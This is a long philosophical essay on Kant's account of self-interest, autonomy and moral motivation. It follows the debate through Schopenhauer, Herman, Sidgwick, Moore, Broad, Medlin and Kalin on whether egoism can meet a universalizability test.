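Kant says at 4:431–432 that he cannot yet prove that there are any categorical imperatives. But he thinks he can show that the imperative itself contains what distinguishes it from a hypothetical one, namely that a will acting from duty renounces all interest. A will that is merely subject to a law may obey because of some interest, as Hobbes's subjects do when they fear the sovereign's punishment more than they want the gains of cheating. But a will that is itself the supreme lawgiver cannot depend on an interest, because it would then need another law to limit its self-love to what could hold for everyone, and so would not be supreme.

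Kant calls this self-legislation autonomy, and he calls it heteronomy when the will takes its law from anywhere else. He thinks all earlier moral philosophers based morality on heteronomy. They saw that duty binds people to laws, but did not consider that these might be people's own laws, so they had to supply an interest that would attract or force people to obey. At 4:433 Kant says this interest might be "one's own interest or someone else's", and that the imperative would be conditional in either case. So someone who helps Ben only because they care about him is still following a hypothetical imperative.

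Kant sorts the rival theories at 4:441 to 4:443 into those based on one's own happiness, on moral feeling, on perfection and on the will of God. He rejects them all but dislikes the first most. He says that good conduct does not always bring happiness, and that making a man prudent is not the same as making him virtuous. His main complaint is that theories based on happiness put the motives for virtue and vice in the same class and "only teach us to draw better calculations". This complaint closely fits Hobbes's reply to the Foole, since Hobbes argued that the Foole had miscalculated. Kant contrasts a man who will not lie because he wants to keep his good name with one who would not lie even if it brought him no disgrace, and only the second still has his reason when nobody can find him out.

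Moral feeling is a better basis for morality than one's own happiness, because its defenders at least say that we value virtue itself and not merely what it brings us. Kant still classes it with happiness, along with Hutcheson's principle of sympathy, because, he says, we can expect every empirical interest to add to our well-being by being agreeable. Butler's argument that pleasure depends on a prior desire is a good reason to resist this. Kant's better argument, on the same page, is that feelings vary too much in strength from person to person to supply a common standard. That would count against sympathy even if sympathy were wholly unselfish.

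The moral agent can still take an interest in the action itself. The renunciation of interest at 4:432 covers only what Kant calls, in the note at 4:413, acting *from* interest. Kant defines an interest in that note as the dependence of an imperfect will on principles of reason. When a man acts from interest, reason only tells him how to satisfy an inclination, and Kant calls his interest "pathological", meaning that it depends on feeling. The dutiful philanthropist cares, perhaps a great deal, whether he helps, but he can recognise that he ought to help without expecting anything from it.

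### The lying promise

Kant's clearest illustration of the universalization test is the man who wants to borrow money on a promise he cannot keep. The Stanford Encyclopedia, broadly following Onora O'Neill and John Rawls, divides the test into four stages. The man first states his maxim, which is to get a loan by a false promise whenever he is short of money. He then recasts it as a law of nature, so that everyone who is short of money always makes such promises.

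At the third stage he tries to conceive of himself acting on his maxim in a world governed by that law. People there would know how borrowers behave and would laugh at their promises. His maxim requires lenders who take a borrower's word, and under the law no lender would, so he cannot conceive of the two together. He therefore has what Kant calls a perfect duty not to act on the maxim, one that allows no exceptions for the sake of inclination. If the maxim had passed, he would have asked at a fourth stage whether he could rationally *will* to act on it in such a world.

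Commentators disagree about what kind of contradiction this is, and Korsgaard describes three readings. On the logical reading, universal lying would destroy the practice of promising, so nobody could make any promise, even a false one. On the teleological reading, promises have the natural purpose of creating trust, and a purposeful system of nature could not contain a law that defeats that purpose. On the practical reading, the man wills to get money by a false promise and also wills a world in which false promises cannot work. Kant writes that the law would make impossible "the promise and the end one might have in making it", which partly supports both the logical and the practical readings. Korsgaard thinks different readings suit different examples, and that Kantians are still looking for one that gives the right answer in every case.

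On the practical reading, the test is not a test of prudence, though it can look like one because the man seems to be worrying that his trick will fail. The trick fails only in the imagined world where his maxim is a law. In the real world, lenders still trust people, and his lie will not turn everyone else into a liar. At 4:402–403 Kant distinguishes asking whether a lie is prudent from asking whether it is right. A prudent man asks whether the loss of trust might harm him more than the lie helps him now, and Kant admits that abandoning a prudent policy of honesty can sometimes be very advantageous. A man who asks whether the lie is right imagines his maxim as a law and does not need to forecast anything. His wish for money does enter the test, because it is the end in his maxim, and universal lying could not defeat his purpose if he had none. But the wish does not decide what he does with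 the result, and if the maxim fails, he has to give it up even when he is sure that the lie would benefit him.

### Refusing help and making exceptions

Another of Kant's examples is a man who is doing well and sees others in great hardship. He could easily help them, but he thinks, "What has it to do with me?" He will not rob or even envy them, but he will not do anything for them either. His maxim is, roughly, to give no help to people in distress so that he can keep his time and money for his own purposes.

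This maxim passes the third stage. Kant thinks humanity could survive under such a law, and even do better than it does when people chatter about sympathy and cheat one another whenever they can. But he holds that the man cannot will the law, because he may one day need other people's love and sympathy, and the law would leave him no hope of getting them. Schopenhauer later attacked this argument as an appeal to self-interest. Korsgaard's account suggests a reply. A rational agent who wills his ends must also will the means to them, and other people's help is one of the most general means there is. The man may therefore face a conflict between two things he wills, even if refusing to help never leaves him worse off.

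A harder case for Kant is the cold man of 4:398, who endures his own troubles and demands that others endure theirs. He seems willing to live by the law he proposes. Kant recognises people of this kind in a note at 4:430, where he distinguishes his principle from the rule that we should not do to others what we do not want done to ourselves. Many people, he says, would gladly agree that others need not help them if they never had to help anyone. So Kant cannot rely on what people are willing to accept. He has to claim that no human being can *rationally* give up all hope of help, since nobody knows what he will want or what he will need in order to get it. This is a strong argument against a healthy man who has given the matter little thought, but it is much less clear that it defeats someone who has thought about drowning alone and would prefer it to a lifetime of obligations.

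After giving his examples, Kant observes that people who do wrong still want the rule to stand, but with an exception for themselves (4:424). If such a person judged everything from the standpoint of reason, he would find a contradiction in his own will, because he would hold both that a principle must bind everyone and that it need not bind him today. In practice he avoids the contradiction by judging the rule from the standpoint of reason and his own case from the standpoint of inclination. He thus treats the universal rule as one that holds only in general.

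This is a good description of how Hume's knave behaves. But Kant thinks it also proves that wrongdoers acknowledge the categorical imperative, and the knave does not have to concede that. He wants other people to respect property, just as he wants other drivers to keep to their side of the road, because he benefits when they do. He can want this without believing that the rule has any authority over him. Kant's description fits someone who feels that he owes an excuse, as many people do, but the knave may not feel that he owes one.

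Korsgaard points out that, under Kant's test, a liar contradicts himself only when he tries to universalize his maxim, not merely by lying. The liar may still ask why he should try to universalize it.

### Humanity as an end

Kant starts his answer by looking for an end that does not depend on anyone's inclinations. At 4:427–428 he argues that ends we set because we want something have value only relative to our wants, so they can support only hypothetical imperatives. A categorical imperative needs an end with absolute worth, and he finds it in rational nature, which he calls "humanity" when he speaks of human beings. He therefore requires us to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. A man who borrows money on a lying promise violates this requirement because the lender could not share the purpose for which the man is using him.

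The argument bears on self-interest because it starts with how each person sees himself. Kant says at 4:429 that everyone necessarily thinks of his own existence as an end in itself, and that every other rational being does the same on the same rational ground. If Anna matters because she is a rational being, then being Anna adds nothing to her claim, and she cannot deny that Ben matters too. An egoist would answer that Anna matters to Anna and Ben to Ben, and that neither has to care about the other. Kant needs the ground to be the same in both cases, and he admits in a footnote that he is only postulating this until the final section.

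Kant also relies more on the formula of humanity than on the universalization test to derive particular duties. According to an editorial note to his text, when he later set out a full system of ethical duties, he connected only the duty of helping others with the idea of universal law and derived the other fifteen from humanity as an end in itself.

### Why Kant argues from freedom

Kant cannot give the knave an interest in universalizing his maxims, because the requirement would then be hypothetical. Kant raises the problem at 4:449, where he asks why he should subject himself to this principle at all and concedes that no interest drives him to it. He can then appeal only to something about willing as such, so he argues from freedom in the third section of the *Groundwork*.

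For Kant, a will is a rational being's power to bring things about by acting. It is free if nothing outside it determines what it does, and he counts the agent's desires as outside it. But he thinks a cause that followed no law would be absurd, so a free will must follow a law of its own. He identifies this law with the principle of acting only on universalizable maxims, and concludes at 4:447 that "a free will and a will under moral laws are the same". A person can be *under* a law and break it, so this conclusion need not rule out freely doing wrong.

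So far Kant has connected freedom with morality without showing that anyone is free or bound by morality, and he does not think that freedom can be proved as a fact. He argues at 4:448 that a being who can act only under the idea of freedom is bound by the same laws as a being who really is free. Someone deciding what to do cannot regard his judgment as the product of an alien impulse, because then he would not be treating it as his own. So when the knave decides that a theft is worth the risk, he has to think that he could decide otherwise. Kant needs the stronger claim that the knave has to think of himself as able to act independently of all his desires. This is less obvious, since the knave may take himself to be freely choosing the best way to satisfy them.

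Kant worries instead that he may be arguing in a circle. Perhaps we regard ourselves as free only because we already think morality binds us, and then use our freedom to explain why it does. He tries to escape the circle by distinguishing two standpoints. When a man considers himself as part of the world he knows through his senses, he sees his actions as effects of his desires, which have causes of their own. When he considers himself as a reasoning being, he thinks of himself as the source of his actions and as a member of what Kant calls the world of understanding. If he belonged only to that world, he would always act on the moral law. Because he also has inclinations, he experiences the same law as something he *ought* to follow. Kant gives the law priority over inclinations because he holds that the world of understanding underlies the world of the senses.

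The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a continuing dispute about whether Kant means two worlds or two perspectives on one world. The second reading requires us to believe less. But if the two perspectives are only ways of looking at the same person, it is harder to see why the reasoning perspective should take priority when they conflict.

Kant looks for confirmation in ordinary life. At 4:454 he says that even the worst scoundrel, if he is used to reasoning at all, wishes he were honest and kind when shown examples of honesty and kindness. The scoundrel cannot expect this change to satisfy any of his inclinations, so Kant infers that he is seeing himself from the standpoint of reason. Some scoundrels surely do have this wish, but Kant merely asserts that no one is like the man in Hume's hardest case, whose heart does not rebel at treachery. According to the encyclopedia, Kant's argument seems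 to fall short of answering people who want a proof that moral requirements bind them.

At 4:459–460 Kant admits that he cannot explain how pure reason could give anyone an interest in the moral law. On his view, we explain an event by bringing it under the causal laws of experience, and we do not experience freedom. Korsgaard describes the usual way of explaining an interest as pointing to another interest that it promotes or a pleasure that it causes. Kant cannot explain moral interest this way, because duty would then serve something else. He accepts that people must take some satisfaction in doing their duty if they are to do it, but he cannot say how a mere thought produces that feeling. He insists only that the law interests us because it is valid for us, not the other way around.

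Kant has to claim that the thought of a law can move someone who expects to gain nothing, whereas a Hobbesian can easily explain why a man keeps a promise when he expects to gain by it. Kant returned to this claim in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), where he gave a fuller account of the feeling he calls respect.

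## Kant on what moves a moral agent, 1788–1797

### Theorems I and II

In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant sorts principles by what leads the will to adopt them. He calls the object a person wants to bring about the "matter" of a principle. If a young man works hard and saves to avoid poverty in old age, the matter of his principle is a comfortable old age, and he adopts the principle because he wants that. In Theorem I (5:21 in the Academy edition), Kant argues that no principle adopted because of a desire for its object can be a practical law.

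Kant gives two reasons why a principle that depends on a prior desire for an object cannot be a law. First, the pleasure a person expects from the object decides his will, and only experience can teach him which objects will please him. Second, people differ in what they enjoy and how much they enjoy it, so a principle that rests on someone's capacity for enjoyment can be his maxim but lacks the necessity of a law, even for him. Even if all finite rational beings happened to enjoy the same things and agreed on how to get them, Kant thinks their agreement would be accidental and so could not supply that necessity.

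Theorem II (5:22) makes a much stronger claim, that every principle of this kind falls under self-love, or the principle of one's own happiness. Kant defines happiness here as a rational being's uninterrupted awareness, throughout his existence, that life is agreeable. If a desire can move someone only through the agreeableness he expects from its object, then anyone who acts on a desire is pursuing some part of his own happiness. Kant makes no exception for refined or generous desires. A man may return unread an instructive book he will never get hold of again, so as not to miss a hunt, or turn away a poor man he usually enjoys helping, because he has just enough money left for the theatre. Kant infers that the man measures all these things on one scale, just as someone spending gold does not care whether it was dug from a mountain or washed out of sand.

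### Wanting someone else's good

Suppose a stranger in another town reads about Ben's illness and wants him to get the dose, and would want this even if he were never to hear what became of Ben. According to Theorem II, the stranger acts on self-love if this wish decides his will. Butler would answer that the wish belongs to the stranger but is a wish for Ben's recovery. Kant's example of the theatregoer does not settle the matter. If the stranger has to choose between paying for Ben's treatment and taking a holiday, his choice shows which he cares about more, but not that he values both for the agreeable feelings they will give him.

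According to Vazquez (2025), in *Kant's Rejection of Stoic Eudaimonism*, most scholars take Kant to hold that every motive except respect for the moral law aims at pleasure. Kant applied the charge of self-love very widely, and on Vazquez's reading he found this error even in the Stoic system, though he thought the Stoics had chosen the right supreme principle, virtue. The Stoics admired the Roman general Regulus, who gave himself up to torture in Carthage rather than break his promise, and they held that he benefited himself by doing so because whatever is honourable is also beneficial.

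Andrews Reath argued in 1989 that Kant was not a hedonist about non-moral motives. On his reading, pleasure helps to explain how people acquire inclinations, but it need not be the object of those inclinations. The stranger may have become charitable because giving once pleased him, but he now wants Ben to get well. Principles based on desire would then belong together because they all base the agent's reasons on his own wants, whatever those wants are. This reading is hard to reconcile with the comparison with gold, where Kant says that only the amount, duration and ease of the pleasure matter to the man's choice. Vazquez points to Johnson's detailed 2005 reply to Reath. *Kant's hedonism* also finds a hedonist theory of happiness in the second *Critique*, alongside Kant's rejection of hedonism in morals.

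Reath's reading leaves Kant with the better argument, which Kant uses a few pages later. He allows that a rational being may will the happiness of others. But if their happiness is the determining ground of his maxim, he must have a want that sympathetic people have, and Kant says we cannot assume that every rational being has it. Kant's objection to the stranger is then that someone without the same sympathy would have no reason to help Ben. This objection holds even if the stranger is completely unselfish. It also makes "self-love" a misleading name for what Kant excludes, because the stranger's goal is not a self-indexed objective.

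Kant then derives a duty to help others from a maxim of self-love. If my maxim aims at my own happiness, I can attribute the same end to every finite being, but Kant says the maxim can become a law only if I include the happiness of others in it. The duty comes from this restriction on the maxim and does not depend on sympathy. The principle still includes my happiness, as one person's among many.

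An egoist would universalize the maxim differently, by letting each person pursue his own happiness. Kant compares the result to Francis I of France pledging to the Emperor Charles V that he wanted whatever his brother Charles wanted. Both rulers wanted Milan, so their agreement set them against each other. Anna and Ben agree in the same way when each adopts the rule "each patient should take it for himself". Kant takes the clash to show that the maxim cannot be a law, though an egoist may doubt that a law has to bring everyone's aims into harmony.

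### The gallows and the fact of reason

If every desire falls under self-love, a moral agent needs some other way of being moved. Kant thinks ordinary people already believe they have one. He imagines a man who claims that his lust is irresistible (5:30). Kant thinks the man could obviously control it if he knew he would be hanged in front of the house as soon as he had satisfied it. Now suppose his sovereign threatens him with immediate execution unless he gives false testimony against an honourable man. He may not dare to say that he would overcome his love of life and refuse, but Kant thinks he must admit that he could. He judges that he can refuse because he is aware that he ought to, and so learns that he is free.

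A Hobbesian can easily explain the first answer, in which one desire gives way to a stronger one. The second is harder to explain, because love of life now gives the man a reason to lie. He cannot expect to benefit from a reputation for honesty, since he will have no further dealings with anyone.

Kant claims only that the man could refuse to lie under threat of death, not that he or many others would. Even this claim is open to challenge. People have died for their children, for honour and out of hatred. The man may think he could refuse because he can imagine another inclination, such as shame at lying or pity for the accused, outweighing his love of life. Kant's inference from "ought" to "can" also requires the man to accept that he ought to refuse regardless of his feelings, and someone who believed that duties lapse under threat of death would reject this premise. The case is persuasive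 mainly to readers who already think the man ought to refuse, as most probably do.

Kant no longer tries to prove that premise. In the *Groundwork* he had argued from freedom to the moral law and worried that his argument was circular. He now says that freedom and the law imply each other, but that we must know the law first, because we are not directly conscious of freedom and experience shows us only natural causes. He calls our consciousness of the law a "fact of reason" because we cannot derive it from anything we knew before. It forces itself on us as a synthetic a priori proposition, meaning one that is neither true by definition nor learned from experience.

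This gets Kant out of the circle but weakens his reply to the moral sceptic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some readers take the *Groundwork* to justify morality by appeal to autonomy, a fact that even a sceptic would have to recognise. A sceptic does not have to recognise the fact of reason. If he says that he is aware of no moral law, Kant can only ask him to look again at his own judgments.

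In Kant's example of such a judgment, someone recommends a steward to you as a man you can trust with all your affairs. The steward is cultivated, prudent and even generous to the poor, but he will use other people's money as his own whenever he is sure nobody will find out. Kant says you would think the person recommending him was mocking you or had lost his senses. Few people would hire this steward, who is much like Hume's knave, but an employer has selfish reasons to avoid him, and a knave would not hire him either. The example shows that people can tell honesty from prudence, but not that honesty binds the steward.

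### Respect

Kant has yet to connect the moral law with human psychology. At 5:72 he sets aside how a law can determine the will, which he still thinks nobody can explain, and asks what effect the law must have on a being with feelings when it determines that being's will.

Kant divides self-regard into fondness for oneself, which he again calls self-love, and satisfaction with oneself, or self-conceit. The moral law limits self-love to what agrees with the law, and Kant calls what remains "rational self-love". The law strikes down self-conceit altogether (5:73). On the next page he adds that self-love becomes self-conceit when it claims the authority to make law. Anna naturally wants the dose before she has any thought of duty. If she accepts that the chart may award it to Ben, her self-love is limited, though she wants the dose as much as ever. If she thinks that her wanting it settles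 the matter and that Ben ought to give way, she is self-conceited, and Kant rejects her claim entirely.

Ware (2014), in *Kant on Moral Sensibility and Moral Motivation*, suggests why people slide from wanting their own happiness to treating it as an authority. Our own desires come to mind first and keep returning, so our happiness seems especially important whenever we deliberate, and we mistake this prominence for authority. Ware compares the effect to the moon, which looks bigger near the horizon even to people who know that it isn't.

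People feel pain when the moral law checks their inclinations, and humiliation when they discover that their claims had no authority. But because the law comes from their own reason, Kant thinks that it also raises them in their own eyes. He calls the combined feeling respect. Kant says that when he meets a humble, plain man more upright than himself, his mind bows whether he likes it or not, because the man's conduct proves that people can obey the law. He observes that we dislike feeling this respect and look for faults in such people to lighten the burden. He even suspects that the same dislike leads people to reduce the moral law to their own well-understood interest. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't answer Hobbes's arguments.

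Commentators disagree about whether the feeling of respect moves anyone to act. Ware describes a driver who sees a police officer and slows down. Having to slow down annoys the driver, but the annoyance comes after the decision and cannot explain it. Respect might likewise come too late to explain the action. Reath accepts this. He thinks that recognition of the law's authority moves the agent and that the feeling is its effect on his inclinations. Kant's claim that reason decides the will "immediately, not by means of an intervening feeling of pleasure or pain" supports this reading. Richard McCarty thinks that action also depends on the feeling, which can be stronger or weaker. His reading fits 5:75, where Kant mentions a feeling that promotes the law's influence on the will, and 5:79, where he calls respect a subjective ground of activity.

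Ware sides with McCarty against Reath but rejects the view that respect and inclination are opposing forces. He thinks we are moved by the self-respect we feel when we find that we can act independently of our inclinations. Kant describes a man who alone knows that he has wronged someone. His dislike of that person, his vanity and his selfishness all incline him to keep quiet. He confesses anyway, and discovers that he does not have to act on these inclinations.

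Even if moral action needs a pleasant feeling, Kant can deny that it falls under self-love, because Theorem II concerns pleasure that comes before the decision and determines it. In a footnote to his preface (5:9), he leaves room for pleasure that only follows the decision. Respect arises from the judgment that the law binds us, so on McCarty's reading an agent can need the feeling without aiming at it. Kant also says that the feeling is inseparable from the idea of the law in every finite rational being. If so, no human case could show whether recognizing the law without the feeling would be enough to move someone, and the dispute has to rest on Kant's texts.

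### Ranking the two incentives

In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant writes that an incentive can determine a free choice only if the person has "incorporated it into his maxim" (6:23–24). An incentive is anything that might move the will, such as hunger, fear or the moral law itself. Henry Allison named this claim the incorporation thesis, and Favaretto (2023) examines the passage in *What Is It to Incorporate an Incentive into a Maxim?* On Kant's view, then, neither respect nor self-love simply overpowers the other. Fear of death alone does not make Anna drink from the vial. She drinks because she has made it her policy to treat that fear as a sufficient reason, and she is responsible for the policy.

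Most Kantians accept the thesis, though some doubt that it covers everything people do. Patrick Frierson thinks that for Kant we sometimes act directly from instinct, and Sven Nyholm argues that the context does not support a claim about all choices. McCarty applies the passage to a choice made outside the world of experience, which appears within that world as a person's character. Favaretto holds that to incorporate an incentive is to form an interest, that is, to represent the incentive by means of reason, and that people can do this without examining their inclinations. This is easier to believe of someone who eats because he is hungry. Kant's account of evil can also hold despite these doubts, since it concerns a person's basic priorities.

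According to that account, everyone incorporates both self-love and the moral law, so good and evil people differ in which incentive they make the condition of the other. *Do good people love themselves?* quotes Kant at 6:36, where he says that a person becomes evil by making self-love "into a condition for compliance with the moral law". If Anna supports the nurse's rule only on condition that it gets her the dose, she has reversed the proper order. She would keep that order if she wanted the dose only on condition that the rule gave it to her. As long as she is the sicker patient, she behaves the same way with either motive.

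"Evil" is a harsh word for this, since it covers Kant's shopkeeper and probably most respectable people. Kant accepts this and allows no middle ground between good and evil character, a position he calls rigorism. Yet many people seem to fall in between. A man may keep his word when doing so means losing his house, but break it under threat of death. Kant has to say that this man's obedience to the moral law was always conditional and that he differs from the shopkeeper only in how much he will sacrifice for it, though most of us think better of him.

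Kant's remedy is to put the moral law back above self-love while keeping both as incentives. He describes it in the part of the *Religion* included in *Critique of Practical Reason and Other Works on the Theory of Ethics*. A person has to change the supreme principle of all his maxims. Kant calls this change a revolution, but in ordinary life it looks like slow and unfinished improvement. The propensity to put self-love first never goes away, so the person has to keep working against it.

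### What remains of one's own happiness

For Kant, a good person still pursues happiness, but only when doing so agrees with the moral law. He holds, for example, that we have an indirect duty to look after our own happiness (4:399), though only because happiness protects us against temptation. He gives the agent's happiness a more secure place in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where he argues that a law of benevolence towards everyone must include the person who follows it, since otherwise it would not cover everyone (6:451). The agent may therefore be benevolent to himself, provided he is benevolent to everyone else as well. Kant makes this a permission rather than a duty because he thinks people unavoidably wish themselves well.

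*Do good people love themselves?* questions that last assumption. People in severe distress sometimes lose interest in their own ends, and Kant probably knew of such a case from his correspondence with Maria von Herbert. Someone in her position might have to start taking her own ends seriously as a matter of duty, and would then be attending to her own welfare without prior self-love to prompt her.

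### The holy will and hidden motives

A holy will, such as God's, necessarily follows the moral law. Kant denies that a divine will has incentives, interests or maxims, because all three presuppose that something within the agent resists the law (5:79). Such a being would not feel respect either, since it has no inclinations for the law to restrain.

A will can be unselfish without being holy. In his 1797 essay on lying from benevolent motives, Kant considers a man whose friend is hiding in his house from a murderer. The murderer asks whether the friend is there, and Kant notoriously says the man may not lie. If the man is willing to lie for his friend's sake, his maxim conflicts with what Kant takes to be his duty, however little he wants for himself. Readers who think he should lie have reason to doubt Kant's account of duty, but they can still accept the distinction between an unselfish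 will and a holy one.

Kant thinks human beings can approach holiness but never reach it. He criticises people who imagine themselves above duty, "like volunteers" who do good because they please and need no command. Someone who liked everything the moral law required could never feel tempted to break it. Kant thinks no creature with needs can reach this state, because its desires have physical causes and will not always coincide with duty.

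A person also cannot be sure how much moral progress he has made. In the *Groundwork* (4:407), whose older English title is *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says that experience cannot establish with certainty a single case of someone acting purely from duty. Even when the sharpest self-examination finds no motive except duty strong enough to explain a great sacrifice, "some secret impulse of self-love" may have been at work. In the *Religion*, Kant extends the doubt to a person's whole character. Neither his inner awareness nor the record of his life can assure him that he has changed for good, because the bottom of his heart is "inscrutable to himself".

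The ranking of incentives makes this doubt hard to avoid, since people with opposite rankings can act the same way for years. Later experimenters studying hidden self-interest could vary what people stood to gain, but they could observe only conduct. If the evidence cannot rule out a secret selfish motive behind a sacrifice, it also cannot establish that there always was one, so the doubt counts against the Hobbesian too. Kant can admit that perhaps nobody has ever acted purely from duty, because his law concerns what people ought to do.

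### A nation of devils

Kant did not think a state had to know its citizens' motives. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he says that even a nation of devils could set up a state, provided they were intelligent (8:366). Each devil wants general laws because they help to preserve him, but is secretly inclined to exempt himself from them. Their constitution must make their selfish aims hold one another in check, so that they behave in public as if they had no such aims.

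Kant concedes to Hobbes that courts, contracts and civil peace can all rest on self-interest. He also expects a good constitution to improve a people's morals, rather than good morals to produce the constitution. But the state can only make a man a good citizen, which for Kant is different from making him morally good. An example in the second *Critique* shows the difference. A man has made it his maxim to increase his fortune by every safe means, and he is holding a deposit whose owner has died and left no record of it. Kant argues that he must return the money, because if everyone could deny a deposit that nobody could prove, there would be no deposits. A purely self-interested man would accept that reasoning, but only as a reason to demand receipts when he deposits his own money. He would still keep the dead man's money, and because nobody could prove the deposit, the laws of his state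 would give him no reason to return it.

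## Can a universal rule still favour one person? 1840–1971

### Schopenhauer on refusing help

Kant tests a maxim by whether the agent can will it as a law for everyone. In *On the Basis of Morality* (1840), the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer asked how the agent could find out what he can will. The agent needs some standard, and Schopenhauer thought the only one available was the agent's own advantage. Schopenhauer's best evidence was that Kant rejects a prosperous man's maxim of refusing help because the man may one day need help himself. He concluded that egoism decides whether the man can will the maxim.

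Schopenhauer found the same reasoning in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, where Kant says that if a man announced he would never help others, everyone would be justified in refusing to help him. On his reading, people agree to be just and kind because they want others to be just and kind to them. He compared them to a miser who hears a fine sermon on charity and is almost tempted to go begging. The categorical imperative would then be hypothetical, since it would bind a man only if he might someday be wronged or need help. A man who was sure he was strong and clever enough never to need anyone could happily will that the strong take whatever they can.

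Part of this charge fails because, as with the lying promise, the man only imagines his maxim as a law, so something other than prudence has to make him apply the test. But Schopenhauer could accept this and still object that once the man applies the test, his interests decide the result. People with better prospects would then have fewer duties, which is hard to reconcile with a law that binds everyone alike.

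Barbara Herman tried to answer this objection in "Mutual Aid and Respect for Persons" (1984). According to *Herman on Mutual Aid (II)* (2012), a critical commentary on her article, she does not think the prudential reading of Kant's example is a crude misunderstanding, but she objects that it makes helping others a kind of insurance, so that a man's duty depends on how likely he is to need help and how much risk he is willing to bear.

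Herman's own argument starts from what human beings need to act at all. They can use their own powers, things, and the services of other people. No one can guarantee that his own powers and possessions will be enough for every end he has. A man could try to avoid this problem by giving up any end that turned out to require help, and Herman calls such a man a "negative Stoic". She replies that he would have to put independence above everything else he values, and that he might need help even to stick to this policy when strongly tempted to abandon it. There are also ends he cannot give up, because without them he could not set or pursue any ends. Herman identifies these with what Kant calls "true needs". Since no human being can be sure of meeting them alone, none can rationally will a world in which nobody helps anyone.

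This is a better answer to Schopenhauer's strong man, because it doesn't depend on the odds that he will fall ill or lose his money. The commentary expresses doubt that Herman's argument avoids appealing to prudence, since the man still seems to accept the duty to get help he needs. But he shares these needs with every other human being. Someone who knew only that he was human could apply the test for him and get the same result, so the needs carry no extra weight because they are *his*. Herman's argument is weaker against a man who would rather die than depend on anyone. To answer him, she has to add that he ought to preserve himself as a rational agent, a duty Kant defends by appealing to humanity as an end in itself.

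Herman also has to accept the surprising result that rational beings who never depended on one another would have no duty to help, although the moral law would still bind them. If the duty covers only true needs, much ordinary kindness is also optional, whereas Kant says in the *Metaphysics of Morals* that we ought to make other people's happiness our end. The commentary also discusses her example of a rich person who gives money away and later cannot afford an important medical treatment. This would be a serious objection to the claim that helping others always benefits the helper, but it is a weaker objection to Herman's claim, which is only that the rich person cannot will that everyone refuse to help.

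### Sidgwick's egoist

The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), described an egoist who accepts Kant's principle and doesn't think it requires him to change anything. Sidgwick had begun as a follower of John Stuart Mill, who taught him both that everyone seeks his own happiness and that everyone ought to seek the general happiness. In a note that his editor later added to the book, Sidgwick recalls asking why he should sacrifice his own happiness to the general happiness. He found no satisfactory answer in Mill, so he turned to Kant and accepted his principle in the form "whatever is right for me must be right for all persons in similar circumstances".

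But Sidgwick saw that a follower of Hobbes could accept it too. The egoist can agree that another man who has to choose between his own happiness and the general happiness ought to choose his own. As a bystander, the egoist would like the man to make the sacrifice, but he does not expect it, just as he would not make it himself. Sidgwick did not think anyone could refute this position.

The egoist holds that everyone should pursue his own interest, which Sidgwick understands as that person's greatest happiness. This principle is universal in form but gives different people conflicting aims, as does the rule that each patient should take the medicine for himself.

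Sidgwick's version of Kant's principle is weaker than Kant's. Kant requires the agent to be able to *will* that everyone act on his maxim, while Sidgwick requires him only to judge that it would be right for them to act on it. An egoist who hopes that other people will sacrifice themselves can meet Sidgwick's requirement but may not meet Kant's. But a Kantian cannot simply insist on the stronger requirement, because Aune and Wood object that Kant never showed why we should accept it.

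Sidgwick thought he could argue with an egoist who claims that his own happiness is good from the point of view of the universe. Such an egoist has to explain why an equal amount of someone else's happiness is not equally good. But if he says only that he ought to take his own happiness as his ultimate end, then, according to *Methods of Ethics*, there "seems no opening" for this argument.

Sidgwick did not think this egoist was mistaken either. He held that it is reasonable, from the point of view of the universe, to prefer the greater good to one's own, but also "undeniably reasonable for the individual to prefer his own". In the preface to his second edition, he said he was no more convinced of one principle than of the other. He called this conflict the dualism of practical reason and traced it to Butler, who had given authority to both conscience and reasonable self-love.

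The dualism would cause no trouble in practice if duty and self-interest always required the same actions. After considering the effects of legal punishment, public opinion and a guilty conscience, Sidgwick concluded that doing one's duty is usually in one's interest in any tolerable society. But he thought experience could not prove that it always is, and he saw no way to establish this without assuming that something like God governs the world. *Sidgwick on Practical Reason* (2001) explains that, for Sidgwick, Kant's maxim cannot decide between the rival methods of ethics, so even utilitarianism has to rest on a separate intuition. An egoist and a utilitarian can both treat similar cases similarly and still disagree about what anyone should do.

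### "My own good"

G. E. Moore, a former student of Sidgwick's at Cambridge, called Sidgwick's tolerance of egoism "absurd". In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore complains that Sidgwick never defined the phrases his egoist relies on, such as "the ultimate rational end for himself". His main argument is against the phrase "my own good". My happiness belongs to me, but Moore denies that its *goodness* can belong to me in the same way. Either it is good that I should be happy, in which case everyone has a reason to promote my happiness so far as they can, or it is not, in which case I have no reason to promote it either. And if the egoist claims that each person's happiness is the sole good, he contradicts himself, because he is saying of many different things that each is the only good thing.

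C. D. Broad answered Moore in "Certain Features in Moore's Ethical Doctrines" (1942) by pointing out that an egoist need not claim that his own happiness is the only good. The egoist can accept that happiness is equally good whoever has it, and still hold that each person has a special obligation to promote his own. That position may be false, but it isn't contradictory. Many people similarly believe that a mother ought to do more for her own child than for a stranger's, though they don't believe that her child's happiness is a better thing.

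Broad seems to be right. Moore assumed that what a person has reason to do depends only on how much good it would bring about, no matter whose good it is. An egoist denies this because he thinks his basic reasons are agent-relative. Moore's argument therefore works only against an egoist who appeals to what is good from the point of view of the universe, and Sidgwick had already answered that kind of egoist. Thomas Nagel later argued against egoism without relying on Moore's account of goodness.

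### Wanting one's rivals to win

In "Ultimate Principles and Ethical Egoism" (1957), the Australian philosopher Brian Medlin argued that the egoist wants inconsistent things. He held that someone who puts forward an ultimate moral principle is expressing an attitude and urging other people to act on it. If an egoist tells everyone to look after their own interests and ignore everyone else's, he wants to come out on top whatever happens to another person, Tom. But when he gives Tom the same advice, he wants Tom to come out on top whatever happens to himself. He cannot consistently want both. He could keep his principle to himself, which would often be prudent, but Medlin denied that he would then have a moral principle.

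Jesse Kalin replied in "In Defense of Egoism" (1970) that believing someone ought to do something does not commit you to wanting him to do it. A chess player may see that his opponent ought to move a bishop and put him in check, but he sits quietly and hopes that his opponent will miss the move. An egoist can take the same attitude to his rivals, though Kalin conceded that the egoist will often have to keep his views to himself.

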